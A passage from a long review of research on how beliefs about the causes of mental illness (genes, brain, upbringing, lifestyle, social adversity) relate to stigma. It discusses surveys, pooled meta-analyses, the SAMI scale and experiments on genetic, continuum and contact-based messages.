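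The questionnaire scored personal stigma, meaning the respondent's own attitudes, from 0 to 36, and the average was 11.13. Each one-unit increase in belief in lifestyle causes was associated with a score 1.36 points higher. For the same increase in belief in psychosocial causes, the score was 0.88 points lower, and for biogenetic causes it was 0.38 points lower. Lifestyle explanations were associated with more stigma even without the insulting item, as attribution theory predicts for causes people can change. People with a diagnosis of depression scored 4.95 points lower than people who had no contact with it, a much larger difference than those associated with beliefs about causes.

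The biogenetic result seems to contradict the German survey of 2011, in which people who favoured biological explanations of depression wanted more distance from those who had it. This may be because Scholze and colleagues used a single stigma score, in which lower blame could have outweighed greater reluctance to have contact. People who favoured psychosocial explanations showed less stigma themselves but thought other people showed more.

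Scholze and colleagues recommend that campaigns say clearly that an unfavourable lifestyle does not cause depression. Their survey can't show that this message would reduce stigma, since people who already dislike those with depression may choose lifestyle explanations to justify their dislike. It also can't establish whether the message is accurate, which is a medical question. A campaign could avoid that question by explaining instead that habits are often hard to change, especially for someone who is already depressed.

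### Upbringing and the blame placed on parents

Standard stigma questions cover only the person described, so they would miss any blame that falls on the parents. In Birtel and Mitchell's survey, belief in upbringing as a cause was almost unrelated to willingness to meet Dev. Birtel and Mitchell also measured stigma by association, the prejudice that spreads to a patient's relatives, by asking participants how they would feel, think and behave if one of their own relatives had depression. White Britons who blamed upbringing said they would feel somewhat more shame and other negative emotions (0.23) and were more inclined to expect others to look down on them (0.30).

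This fits the idea that upbringing explanations shift blame onto the family, but the evidence is indirect because participants were not asked whether Dev's parents were at fault. The association was also absent in the South Asian sample. White Britons who blamed upbringing also thought Dev more likely to be violent (0.31), so the explanation may still carry some stigma for the person.

Spiritual explanations can also imply that parents are to blame. In the focus groups on psychosis, relatives had suggested that participants became ill through "not being raised religiously", which makes the parents responsible for a spiritual failing. Birtel and Mitchell note that parents of children with mental disorders may also come to believe they have failed to be good parents.

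Scholze and colleagues found that psychosocial beliefs were less strongly associated with low stigma among people whose relative or friend had a diagnosis than among people with no contact. They recommend teaching relatives about biogenetic causes in particular. The difference may arise because relatives hear a psychosocial explanation as an accusation, but the survey did not measure guilt. The group also included friends, who would have less reason to feel accused.

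Explaining mental illness by upbringing may also lead to essentialist thinking. Huggard and O'Connor (2023), in *How does the public understand the causes of mental disorders?*, point out that people may see childhood as fixing someone's nature, much as they see genes. By contrast, somebody can recover from a car crash. Psychologists call the belief that social origins determine what people are "social essentialism", and have linked it with prejudice against other nationalities. If it applies to mental illness, a bad upbringing could make John, the man in the schizophrenia vignette, seem permanently damaged. The usual prediction that only inborn causes have this effect would then be too narrow.

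The Irish press seldom attributes mental illness to the family environment. Huggard and O'Connor found 628 causal explanations in 1,892 national news articles from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned mental disorders. Only 4.6% of the explanations concerned the family environment, while 20.9% concerned life events and 11.3% biology. About half came from people describing their own illness, who may be reluctant to blame their parents in a newspaper.

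### Dividing up "social causes"

A questionnaire that averages upbringing, poverty, bereavement and war into one "social" score can't detect any of these differences. Huggard, Nearchou and O'Connor (2025) make this criticism of earlier research in *The development and validation of the Social Attributions for Mental Illness (SAMI)*. That research mostly used such a score as a comparison for biological explanations. They argue that blaming inequality might encourage political action, while blaming family dynamics might increase stigma, and that an average would conceal both effects.

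To build a more detailed scale, they collected possible causes from their study of Irish newspapers, from 37 systematic reviews and from the answers of 120 members of the public. They reduced these to 50 items and gave them to 500 people in Ireland and the United Kingdom, each of whom read vignettes about depression, schizophrenia, PTSD and anorexia. Participants rated how important every item was as a cause of each condition. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions people tend to answer alike, and kept 33 items in four groups:

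| SAMI group | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Life circumstances | 13 | Poverty, poor housing, loneliness, a stressful job |
| Violence and abuse | 8 | Child neglect, sexual abuse, domestic violence |
| Relational challenges | 6 | Not fitting in, pressure and expectations, problems with a partner |
| Sociopolitical turmoil | 6 | Armed conflict, political instability, natural disasters |

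The groups are still broad. One includes both infertility and income inequality, although people would probably respond to them quite differently. The scale also has no item about ordinary parenting, such as strictness or lack of affection, so it can measure beliefs about child abuse but not the wider belief that someone's upbringing made them ill.

There are also technical doubts about the scale. The researchers planned to find the groups of items in half of the sample and confirm them in the other half, but 250 people were too few, so they reused the first half to confirm them. About two-thirds of the items were more strongly related to their group for some conditions than for others, so a higher score for PTSD than for schizophrenia may partly reflect a change in what the items mean to people. The scale has so far had its main test only in Ireland and the United Kingdom, where few participants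 would have mentioned spirits or karma.

Huggard and O'Connor (2025), in *Public endorsement of social explanations for mental illness*, used the four groups to study social distance in 500 people from the same two countries. Participants rated violence and abuse as the most important cause of depression, PTSD and anorexia, and biology as the most important cause of schizophrenia. Overall, people who gave more weight to sociopolitical turmoil wanted less social distance, and those who gave more weight to biology wanted more. Ratings of life circumstances, violence and abuse, and relational challenges were not associated with social distance.

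This supports the criticism of a single social score, since averaging the four groups would have diluted the one association with tolerance. Attribution theory doesn't easily explain the pattern, because abused children and civilians in a war both lack control over what happens to them. Political views may also explain the pattern. In the study that developed the scale, people on the left gave more weight to social causes in 13 of 16 comparisons, and they may also be more willing to say that they would accept a neighbour with schizophrenia. If so, telling the public more about war and political instability might not make anyone more tolerant.

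## Pooled studies of biological explanations and stigma

Many of the surveys described so far were too small to detect a modest link between causal beliefs and stigma, and some contradict one another. A meta-analysis can make such a link easier to detect by combining the results of many studies. Researchers have published several meta-analyses of biogenetic explanations since 2013. The pooled experiments mostly suggest that a biogenetic explanation reduces blame and makes people more pessimistic about recovery. The results on social distance are much less clear.

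### How to read a pooled result

An experimenter might give one group a biological explanation of depression and another group a different explanation, then ask everyone how much they blame the person described. Experiments use different questionnaires, so a meta-analyst first puts the results on a common scale, usually by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Hedges' g is this figure reduced slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. With 20 people in each group, the reduction is about 2%.

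The meta-analyst then averages the results, giving larger studies more weight. If experiments with 40, 100 and 400 participants found effects on blame of −0.6, −0.3 and −0.2, their simple average would be −0.37, but weighting them by sample size gives −0.25. Most of the analyses below use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. The pooled figure is then an average of different effects, and in some settings the explanation may have no effect or the opposite one.

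A g of 0.3 is a small difference. If g is 0.3 for pessimism and scores follow a bell curve, about 62 of every 100 people who read a biological explanation will be more pessimistic than the average person who read another explanation, compared with 50 if the explanation made no difference. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read the biological explanation would be the more pessimistic about 58% of the time. We can't tell from these figures how many people changed their minds, because the same g could result from everyone becoming slightly more pessimistic or a few people becoming much more so.

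Surveys yield correlations instead. Doubling a small correlation roughly converts it to standard deviations, so a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. But Loughman and Haslam caution that the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

### The population surveys

A 2011 systematic review collected 32 representative population surveys, with 72,963 respondents in total, from reports published before July 2010. The reviewers listed which associations were statistically significant instead of calculating an average effect. This method is cruder because it treats a small survey that could have missed an effect the same as a large one that found almost none.

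Most associations between biogenetic beliefs and social distance were not significant. The significant ones mostly concerned schizophrenia, where people who held biogenetic beliefs usually wanted more distance. Results for depression tended in the same direction but were less consistent. A few surveys about mental illness in general found that biogenetic beliefs were associated with less distance.

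The reviewers found no published population survey that tested the campaigns' main assumption, that people with biogenetic beliefs blame patients less. In their own unpublished data from Germany, Slovakia, Novosibirsk in Russia and Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, they found no significant link between these beliefs and blame in any of the four places.

They also asked whether less blame would make people more accepting. In eight surveys that compared predictors of social distance, belief that the mentally ill are dangerous or unpredictable was consistently a strong predictor, while belief that they are responsible usually had a weak effect or none. In rural India, people who attributed the problem to personal weakness wanted less distance. In all 30 national surveys of a 2006 European study, more people thought the mentally ill were unpredictable or dangerous than thought they were to blame. So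 a campaign that reduced blame would often be correcting a less common belief that has little connection to rejection.

Blame may matter more for public policy than for personal contact. In one German survey, people who thought those with depression were responsible for it were more willing to cut spending on their care. A message that reduced blame could therefore protect funding even if it didn't make people more willing to have contact with those who are depressed. The review found no evidence from population surveys that biogenetic explanations reduce blame, but experiments are a better test of whether they do.

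### Three sets of pooled results

*The 'side effects' of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) pooled 28 experiments, with 1,207 to 3,469 participants per outcome. The same researchers also pooled 25 correlational studies of the general public that year. Loughman and Haslam's 2018 meta-analysis covered only explanations that involve the brain or nervous system, such as brain disease and chemical imbalance, and included 7 experiments and 19 correlational studies. A Korean meta-analysis published in 2023 again covered biogenetic explanations in general, with 24 experiments and 20 correlational studies.

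In the table, g and d are differences measured in standard deviations, and r is a correlation. Positive figures mean that biological explanations are associated with more of the outcome. Asterisks mark statistically significant results, and the number of studies for each outcome is in brackets where known.

| Outcome | Design | Kvaale and colleagues, 2013 | Loughman and Haslam, 2018 | Korean meta-analysis, 2023 |
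|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Experiments | g = −0.32* | g = −0.24 (4) | d = −0.20* (11) |
| Blame | Correlational | r = −0.19* | r = 0.04 (8 or 9) | d = 0.03 (3) |
| Perceived dangerousness | Experiments | g = 0.20* | g = 0.25* (4) | d = 0.13* (7) |
| Perceived dangerousness | Correlational | r = 0.09* | r = 0.14 (11) | d = 0.37* (5) |
| Social distance | Experiments | No reliable effect | g = 0.22* (3) | No significant effect (7) |
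| Social distance | Correlational | r = 0.05* | r = 0.10 (17) | d = 0.06 (11) |
| Prognostic pessimism | Experiments | g = 0.26* | g = 0.32* (5) | d = 0.22 (11) |
| Prognostic pessimism | Correlational | No studies | No studies | Too few to pool (2) |
| Favourable view of seeking help | Experiments | Not covered | Not covered | d = 0.35 (7) |
| Favourable view of seeking help | Correlational | Not covered | Not covered | d = 0.44* (6) |

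The studies in the three columns overlap. Of the 26 studies in the 2018 analysis, 17 were already in the 2013 analyses, and at least four of its seven experiments are also in the Korean analysis. The columns therefore agree partly because they include some of the same studies.

### Blame, danger and pessimism

The experiments support the campaigners' claim that biological explanations reduce blame. All three estimates are negative, and in the largest set of experiments blame fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Loughman and Haslam concluded that brain-based explanations, unlike biogenetic explanations in general, do not reduce blame. Their experiments are weak evidence for this, because the confidence interval (−0.73 to 0.26) is compatible with either a large reduction or a modest increase.

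Loughman and Haslam reply that a small number of results can't be the whole explanation, because their correlational analysis of blame included more results than the 2013 analysis and still found no reduction. But the interval for their analysis was also wide (−0.26 to 0.33) and included the 2013 correlation of −0.19. It seems that nobody yet knows whether brain explanations reduce blame less than genetic ones do. Loughman and Haslam call for experiments that compare the two directly.

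The correlational evidence on blame is less consistent. In the 2013 analysis, biological explanations were significantly associated with less blame among students but not in community samples, which may be why the population surveys in the 2011 review did not show the association. Students may be more used to the idea that a biological cause removes responsibility, or students who know more psychology may both favour biological causes and avoid blaming patients.

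The experiments and surveys in all three analyses found links with perceived danger in the same direction, although Loughman and Haslam's correlation was not significant. Loughman and Haslam counted any measure of dangerousness, fear, unpredictability or risk to self or others, so their figures can't separate fear of the person from concern about self-harm.

The experimental results are most consistent for pessimism, with estimates between 0.22 and 0.32. The Korean estimate narrowly missed significance, possibly because the researchers combined patients with the general public. Among the public alone, a biogenetic explanation increased pessimism by 0.31, close to the 2018 figure. Among patients the estimate was −0.42, meaning less pessimism, but the interval (−1.19 to 0.34) was wide enough that the true effect could be in either direction. The 2013 experiments also combined different groups,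 including lay people, professionals and people with psychological problems, according to *Q: Is Addiction a Brain Disease or a Moral Failing? A: Neither*.

### Why the designs seem to disagree on social distance

In 2013 the correlational studies found that people with biogenetic beliefs wanted more distance from people with mental illness, while the experiments found no typical effect. This difference could arise if people who are already uneasy about mental illness prefer biological explanations. That preference would produce an association in surveys but not in experiments, which assign explanations at random.

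However, the surveys and experiments may not contradict each other, because the experiments could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the surveys. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. With a difference that small, someone who holds a biogenetic explanation would want more distance than someone who doesn't about 53% of the time, which is barely more than chance. Such a weak association can be statistically significant in a survey analysis with thousands of participants. An experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, and the largest of the four experimental analyses in 2013 had 3,469 participants in total.

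The 2018 analysis found that brain explanations increased social distance in experiments, but it included only three studies, and the confidence interval (0.01 to 0.43) nearly included zero. The Korean analysis included seven experiments and found no significant effect. A single short explanation therefore probably has little average effect on willingness to have contact with people who have a mental illness. This doesn't support the hope that biological explanations would make the public more welcoming, but it also supports critics of those explanations less than the results on pessimism do.

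A person who reads a one-paragraph explanation and then rates a stranger may also react differently from someone who has heard that explanation for years and has a neighbour with schizophrenia.

### Differences between disorders

In the 2013 correlational analysis, biological explanations were significantly associated with seeing patients as dangerous for every disorder examined. The association with wanting distance from patients was significant for schizophrenia in particular, as in the 2011 review. The association with less blame was also significant for schizophrenia, so people who explained it biologically tended to blame patients less but still want to keep away from them.

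The Korean researchers divided the disorders into psychotic, neurotic (their term for conditions such as depression and anxiety) and mental disorders in general. In experiments, a biogenetic explanation significantly reduced blame only for mental disorders in general (−0.29). This doesn't show that the explanation fails to reduce blame for schizophrenia or depression, because few experiments covered each group and the researchers did not test whether the groups differed.

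Loughman and Haslam also list correlations by disorder, but these are hard to trust. For social distance, they give 0.08 for depression, 0.17 for schizophrenia and 0.34 for other conditions, yet the overall figure is only 0.10. For danger, the interval for other conditions doesn't contain the estimate. The intervals for several subgroups are also far narrower than the overall ones, which suggests they were weighted differently. Two extreme results from one study also affected the analysis, and Loughman and Haslam found no reason to exclude them.

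Addiction is the most interesting exception, because people are readier to blame those who have it. *Exploring the Social Constructions of ‘Addiction’ and the Consequences of their Application* (Rowe, 2021) pooled eight results on biological explanations of addiction, mostly about alcohol and mostly measuring social distance. Biological explanations were associated with slightly less stigma, but the correlation of −0.05 (interval −0.13 to 0.03) is too small and uncertain to count as a benefit. It also isn't new evidence, since the data include the American, German and Singaporean surveys described earlier.

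Results varied a good deal across the studies Rowe pooled. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results comes from real differences between studies rather than chance, was 80%. The studies used different definitions of a biological cause, including genes, brain disease, chemical imbalance and the belief that an addicted person cannot change. That belief is close to pessimism itself, so a study that counts it as a biological explanation partly creates the association it is meant to measure.

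The newest review, *The Role of Genetic Explanations of Substance Use Disorders in Shaping Stigma* (Thijssen, Veeneman and colleagues, 2026), also concerns addiction. It examined 11 studies without pooling them and concluded that genetic explanations are consistently associated with less blame, while results for danger, fear and social distance are mixed. "Consistently" is slightly too strong for the experiments. Three of the four that measured blame found that genetic information reduced it. The fourth, with addiction professionals, found that the information had no effect, although professionals who already believed in genetic causes blamed people less.

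### Seeking help

Supporters of biological explanations often care more about treatment than about neighbourliness towards people with mental illness. The Korean meta-analysis was the first to pool results on attitudes to seeking help. In its correlational studies, people with biogenetic beliefs viewed seeking help more favourably (0.44, the largest average in the table). If this holds, about two-thirds of them view it more favourably than the average person without those beliefs.

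The link was strong in Eastern countries (0.73) and not significant in Western ones. The researchers suggest that people in Eastern countries more often see mental illness as a personal weakness or a family conflict, so seeing it as a treatable medical problem makes more difference there. This is plausible, but the comparison used only six correlational studies across both regions.

It is much less certain that telling people about biology makes them readier to seek help. The experimental estimate was similar in size (0.35), but its interval ran from −0.39 to 1.09. As in the American surveys, familiarity with psychiatry could explain the correlation. People who favour help in a questionnaire also may not go on to make an appointment.

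### Missing studies and the choice of comparison

A meta-analysis can only include reported results, so if experimenters who find nothing tend not to publish, its average will be too large. This publication bias is worst among small studies, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. Analysts look for it by checking whether small studies tend to report larger effects than large ones. Kvaale and colleagues warned that their result on danger might reflect publication bias, but gave no such warning about blame or pessimism. The later Korean estimate for danger was smaller, 0.13 instead of 0.20. Publication bias in the first estimate could explain the difference, but the two analyses also included different studies.

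Loughman and Haslam reported no test for publication bias, and a test could have detected little with only three to five experiments per outcome. The 2013 analysis averaged almost 14 experiments per outcome, so its results deserve more weight. The shortage of experiments is odd given the size of the literature. *Causal beliefs about mental illness* (2024), a review that maps the whole field without pooling results, included 3,838 articles. The Korean meta-analysis seems to be the most recent one on biogenetic explanations in general.

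Every experiment in the 2018 analysis also compared a brain explanation with a psychosocial one, such as stress or a difficult childhood, so the results can't show which of the two changed people's attitudes. For example, people might rate a patient's dangerousness at 5 out of 10 when they hear no explanation, 5 when they hear about a chemical imbalance and 4.5 when they hear about a bereavement. An experiment that compared only the last two groups would find that the brain explanation made the patient seem more dangerous than the psychosocial one did, even though only the psychosocial one had any effect. It could find the same difference if the brain explanation had raised the rating. More studies of the same kind would not solve this problem, because telling these cases apart requires a group that hears no explanation.

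The Korean analysis included experiments with both kinds of comparison. This could be why it found a smaller effect on perceived danger than the 2018 analysis and no clear effect on the desire for social distance, but chance could also explain both differences.

Psychosocial explanations also differ from one another in how they relate to stigma. In an experiment in Leigh Huggard's doctoral thesis, *Public Perceptions of the Social Determinants of Mental Illnesses* (2025), people who read that violence and abuse cause depression rated a person with depression as more dangerous. A biological explanation would seem less stigmatizing compared with that explanation than compared with one based on bereavement.

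In research on addiction, the comparison may instead exaggerate how much genetic explanations reduce blame. Thijssen and colleagues point out that nearly all the experiments told participants either that genes caused the addiction or that they did not. Learning that someone's genes had nothing to do with their drinking removes a possible excuse, so some of the difference in blame may come from the comparison group blaming the drinker more. The either/or message is also false, and they think an accurate explanation might cause less fear but also reduce blame less.

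Campaign planners choosing between a message about brains and one about stress can learn a fair amount from the existing experiments, provided their audience resembles the participants. To decide whether to mention causes at all, they need experiments that include a group given no explanation.

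## Experiments that change the explanation people are given

Pooled averages leave out what the comparison group in each experiment heard and whether the researchers measured behaviour or only opinions. Both details affect what an experiment can show.

### How people treat a partner

*The Americanization of Mental Illness* (Watters, 2010) describes one of the few experiments to measure behaviour, which Sheila Mehta and Amerigo Farina published in 1997. Participants believed they were doing a learning task with another volunteer, who was really working for the researchers. When the two exchanged personal details, the partner mentioned having had a mental illness. The partner told some participants that it came from childhood events, and told others that it was a disease like any other, which had affected the partner's biochemistry. Participants then had to teach the partner a pattern of button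 presses, and could signal a mistake only by giving an electric shock, which they could set anywhere from barely noticeable to somewhat painful. Those who had heard the disease explanation raised the shock level faster.

This suggests that a biological explanation can make people harsher even when it gives them a reason not to blame. But the childhood story may instead have made participants gentler, and the disease story may have had no effect. Some participants may also have thought that a partner with a biochemical problem needed a stronger signal to learn, which would be condescending rather than hostile. Giving shocks in a laboratory is also very different from deciding whether to rent someone a room.

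Kroska, Harkness and colleagues (2014), in *Illness Labels and Social Distance*, found only three studies from the previous 20 years that measured behaviour towards someone with a psychiatric label, including Mehta and Farina's. In their own experiment, female students worked over a computer with a supposed teammate, who said she had been in hospital for depression, schizophrenia or food poisoning, or had not been in hospital. The researchers then gave each student several chances to avoid her with a respectable excuse. They analysed 110 students, leaving out 24 who suspected that the teammate didn't exist.

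The students avoided the former psychiatric patients more than the woman with no hospital history but rated them just as likable, so a questionnaire about liking would not have detected the avoidance. The students also avoided the woman who had had food poisoning, which is clearly a physical illness and passes quickly. Kroska and colleagues did not vary the cause of the mental illness, so they did not directly test the effect of explanations. But their results suggest that people may avoid a former patient without blaming her or thinking her permanently defective.

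### A genetic cause and the person's relatives

Phelan (2005), in *Geneticization of Deviant Behavior and Consequences for Stigma*, reports an experiment within a national telephone survey in the United States. Interviewers spoke to 1,241 adults in 2002 and 2003, a response rate of 62%. *Effects of Attributing Serious Mental Illnesses to Genetic Causes*, which uses the same survey, gives the wording of the descriptions that respondents heard. In one version, Anne is a 25-year-old with a steady job who comes to believe that people are spying on her, and hears voices. She spends two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, where she learns that she has schizophrenia, and has now been out for six months and is doing OK. The interviewer adds that, according to an expert in genetics, her problem was either strongly genetic, partly genetic or not genetic. Other respondents heard about depression.

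Respondents who heard a genetic explanation thought the illness was more serious and more likely to last, and that the person's siblings and children were more likely to develop it. The explanation did not change their willingness to have contact with the ill person or their views on whether such a person should have children. But it made them want more distance from the person's sibling, especially in dating, marriage or having children.

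*How Will the Mild Encephalitis Hypothesis of Schizophrenia Influence Stigmatization?*, which evidently describes the same survey, reports that only one of attribution theory's predictions held: people who accepted a genetic explanation favoured milder punishment for violence.

The result for siblings fits essentialism, but it could also have more ordinary explanations. Schizophrenia runs in families, so someone thinking about having children may reasonably consider a partner's family history, even though most siblings of people with schizophrenia never develop it. The comparison group also heard an expert rule out genes, so part of the difference may come from reassurance about the sibling in that group rather than new worry in the other.

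People can be stigmatized for a relative's mental illness even if they share no genes with that relative. *Research reveals people desire social distance from spouses*, from KU News, describes Elizabeth Felix's study of attitudes to the husbands and wives of people with mental illness. Felix suggests that people may assume a man whose wife is ill must be unsupportive or even abusive. A genetic explanation of the wife's illness might protect her husband from that suspicion but make people less willing to accept her brother as a son-in-law.

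Respondents who heard a genetic cause were also less optimistic that a mental health professional could help with problems like Anne's. Taking into account their belief that the illness would last reduced this effect by only 10%, so that belief was not the main reason. Of the 601 respondents who heard these vignettes, the analysis included only the 426 who remembered the stated cause and agreed with it. Excluding the others weakens the random assignment, although the groups still had similar backgrounds.

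### Genetic explanations compared with no explanation

*Causal Explanations, Treatability, and Mental Illness Stigma* (Elliott, Ragsdale and LaMotte, 2023) reports an experiment conducted in late 2022 with a representative sample of 1,607 American adults. Each participant read about one person with schizophrenia, major depression, alcohol use disorder, opioid use disorder or distress too mild for a diagnosis. The text gave a genetic cause, an environmental cause, both or no cause. It also either described the problem as treatable with medication or psychotherapy, or did not mention treatment. There were 40 versions (5 × 4 × 2), each read by about 40 people.

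Participants who read the genetic explanation were less willing to have contact with the person than those who read no explanation. Thijssen and colleagues report a difference of 0.20 points, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a random pair with one reader from each group, the one who read about genes would want more distance about 56% of the time.

The predictions of attribution theory and essentialism differ most on this result, which supports essentialism. It isn't decisive, because the experimenters measured only social distance and optimism about recovery, not how dangerous the person seemed. If the genetic explanation also made the person seem more dangerous, Corrigan's version of attribution theory could also explain the result. Elliott, Ragsdale and LaMotte add that the effect did not depend on the diagnosis. But only about 80 people read each combination of diagnosis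 and cause, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference between, say, schizophrenia and depression.

Elliott and Ragsdale (2024), in *Nature and/or Nurture*, ran a similar experiment with 1,849 people in 2021 and 2022 and found a less negative result for genes. The genetic explanation alone did not significantly reduce stigma, and there were signs that it made people more pessimistic. Environmental stress was the most helpful explanation. People who read it were less likely to expect violence, more willing to have contact with the man described and more hopeful that treatment would help him than people who read no explanation. They were also more likely to say that he had a mental illness, so campaigners don't need biology to persuade the public that a problem is an illness.

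Some participants read that both genes and stress were responsible. They too were more willing to have contact with the man than people who read no explanation, but Elliott and Ragsdale found that the combined explanation did less to reduce fear of violence and support for coercion than the one that blamed only stress. The combined explanation is still an attractive choice for a campaign because it is the most accurate of the three.

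Experiments on addiction have had mixed results on whether genetic explanations reduce the desire for social distance. Strzelecki and Waldron told some of their 449 participants that a person with alcohol use disorder had a genetic predisposition, and those participants wanted slightly less distance from the person. Sattler and colleagues ran a similar experiment on alcohol and cocaine with a sample of 2,795 and found no effect on avoidance, fear or perceived danger. The table compares the experiments on genetic explanations.

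| Experiment | Conditions described | What the comparison group heard | Effect on distance from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phelan | Schizophrenia, depression | Genes were not the cause | None |
| Elliott and Ragsdale | Schizophrenia, depression, alcohol dependence, mild distress | Nothing about the cause | No significant reduction |
| Elliott, Ragsdale and LaMotte | Schizophrenia, depression, alcohol and opioid use disorders, mild distress | Nothing about the cause | More distance |
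| Strzelecki and Waldron | Alcohol use disorder | Nothing, or no genetic predisposition | Slightly less distance |
| Sattler and colleagues | Alcohol and cocaine addiction | No genetic predisposition | None |

The fourth comparison is uncertain because Thijssen and colleagues describe it differently in their table and text. Strzelecki and Waldron's participants also blamed the person less, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on blame was 0.71 in an experiment by Lebowitz and Appelbaum, where the comparison group heard that genes definitely weren't the cause. If Strzelecki and Waldron's comparison group heard nothing, the difference between the two effects supports the suspicion that denying a genetic cause makes people blame the person more.

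Sometimes the explanation makes almost no difference. In *The Depression Schema*, Thibodeau, Fein and colleagues (2015) ran an online experiment with 1,102 Americans, who read about Jenny or Mark, a college student with depression. Half of the participants also read about differences in the brains of depressed people. Separately, a third read that depression is 40–50% heritable and runs in the student's family, a third read that the student's father had died, and the rest read about no cause. None of this changed participants' empathy or their scores on a 15-item stigma scale. But the average stigma score was only 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little room for it to fall.

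In an earlier experiment in the same paper, participants thought the student was less responsible when the text called the problem "depression" or a "neurological disorder" than when it only listed the symptoms. The two labels reduced perceived responsibility by about the same amount, so naming the problem seems to have mattered more than making it sound biological. But 52% of those who read "neurological disorder" recommended medication, compared with 32% of those who read "depression".

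*Comparison of the Effects of a Genetic, a Mild Encephalitis* (Haouchet, Harder and Müller, 2021) also found no significant differences. The researchers told 333 German students that schizophrenia-like symptoms often come from more than 100 genes, from a mild inflammation of the brain, or from family life, especially the early relationship between mother and child. Students who read the family explanation wanted slightly more distance than the others. That explanation resembles the discredited theory of the schizophrenogenic mother, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an explanation based on poverty or bereavement.

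### Expectations of violence

*The Social Construction of Dangerousness*, a conference abstract from August 2026, reports a much larger experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 5,368 people. The researchers varied the diagnosis, the cause and the treatment a doctor recommended, then asked separately about violence towards others and self-harm. Participants expected more violence towards others from people with schizophrenia or a substance use disorder, and more self-harm from people with any of the diagnoses. Only expected violence towards others was associated with a greater desire for distance.

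Genetic explanations made participants expect less violence towards others, and trauma-based explanations had a larger effect. The genetic result conflicts with the mixed-blessings account and the pooled experiments, in which biological explanations made people seem slightly more dangerous. Some of those pooled figures combined violence with unpredictability and self-harm, which may partly explain the conflict, and the comparison group may also matter. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the reduction could be too small to be useful.

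The trauma result also seems to contradict the experiment in Huggard's thesis, in which people thought a depressed person was more dangerous after reading that violence and abuse cause depression. The wording may explain this, because "trauma" could suggest a survivor of a car crash or a war, while "violence and abuse" could suggest someone who learned violence at home.

The researchers assigned the message about trauma at random, so the experiment can show that the message lowered expectations of violence. There is weaker evidence that expecting less violence made people want less social distance, because the researchers did not assign those expectations at random.

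### Treatable and changeable conditions

In the late-2022 experiment, describing the problem as treatable made people more optimistic about recovery but less willing to have contact with the person. If people reject patients because they think genes and brains are fixed, this description should have made them more willing. Reducing prognostic pessimism therefore does not automatically reduce social distance.

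Elliott, Ragsdale and LaMotte's measures don't show why this happened. Participants may have taken the mention of treatment as a sign the problem was serious, especially when the text otherwise described ordinary distress. They may also have thought the person should get treatment before making friends. People might react better to somebody who has already been treated, like Anne, who has left hospital and is coping, than to somebody described only as treatable.

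Haouchet and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment, in which people had a more positive attitude to someone with a biologically caused illness if they also learned that it was treatable. In the 2026 conference abstract, participants expected less violence in most cases when a doctor recommended medication, but a recommendation of psychotherapy had no effect. The trauma explanation also helped less when it appeared with a recommendation of medication. Perhaps that recommendation made participants think the person had a damaged brain rather than an understandable reaction to events.

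Another approach is to tell people that biology matters but can change. *Biology, Society, or Choice* reports that a short audiovisual presentation by Lebowitz and colleagues about how the brain responds to its surroundings reduced pessimism among people with depression who favoured biological explanations. People judging someone else's illness may respond differently, because they can believe that a person may recover and still not want to live next door to them while they are ill.

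Convincing people that a treatment can produce a change may also not be enough to alter what they want. In *Framing Effects of Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression on Perceptions of Believability*, participants who read a biological account of how talking therapy works found it more believable that the therapy could change the biology of depression. In a second study, however, matching the description to participants' own beliefs about the causes of depression did not make the therapy seem more acceptable or credible.

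### Symptoms as a matter of degree

Continuum messages say that mental illness differs from ordinary experience only in degree, without specifying a cause. They are meant to counter the idea that patients are a different kind of person. *Continuum beliefs and mental illness stigma* (Peter, Schindler and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that people with continuum beliefs wanted somewhat less social distance from patients (a correlation of −0.17).

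The review also covered 11 experiments that tried to change these beliefs. Ten did, but stigma often stayed the same. In two of the experiments, a continuum message significantly reduced the desire for distance compared with a control group, and in four it had no significant effect on that desire. One found that the message increased fear. Perhaps some people find it unpleasant to be told that they have something in common with a person who hears voices.

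Stricker, Jakob and Pietrowsky (2023), in *Associations of continuum beliefs with personality disorder stigma*, found that a large change in belief produced only a small change in attitude. They gave 848 German-speaking adults one of two invented newspaper articles. In one, a fictitious researcher said that people with and without a personality disorder differ only in degree. In the other, the same researcher said there were no grey areas. Those who read the first article scored 0.99 standard deviations higher on continuum beliefs than those who read the second, but only 0.14 lower on desired social distance and 0.17 lower on prejudice.

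This is unsurprising, because continuum beliefs and social distance had a correlation of −0.19 in the same study. Even if the belief caused the entire correlation, raising it by one standard deviation should reduce the desire for distance by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The same reasoning applies to causal beliefs, whose correlations with stigma are often even smaller. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the article that denied any grey areas may have caused some of the difference by making people less accepting.

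Peter and colleagues suspect that continuum messages work better when they include the reader. People can agree that symptoms exist on a scale and still regard patients as "them", but this is harder once they agree that "we are all sometimes like this person". Only about a third of the public agree with that statement when the person has schizophrenia, where the message is most needed, compared with roughly half when the person has depression.

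A campaign that presented psychosis as an extreme version of normal life could also plausibly discourage someone from getting help. *Differentiating the potential of continuum beliefs to reduce the public stigma*, a cross-sectional survey, warns that people with continuum beliefs may be less likely to recognise schizophrenia as an illness and to recommend psychiatric treatment for it. The survey can't show that the beliefs cause this.

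### Personal contact

A programme can introduce people to someone who has experienced mental illness instead of explaining the illness to them. In 2012 Corrigan and colleagues pooled 72 studies of attempts to reduce stigma. Among adults, this kind of contact improved attitudes more than education did, and meeting someone in person worked better than watching a video. Among adolescents, education worked better than contact.

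This makes contact a serious alternative to any causal message, though the two overlap. A speaker who has recovered from psychosis will probably say what they think caused it, and the audience can see that recovery is possible. Organisers tend to choose speakers who are well and engaging, so the benefit may not extend to a neighbour who is acutely ill.

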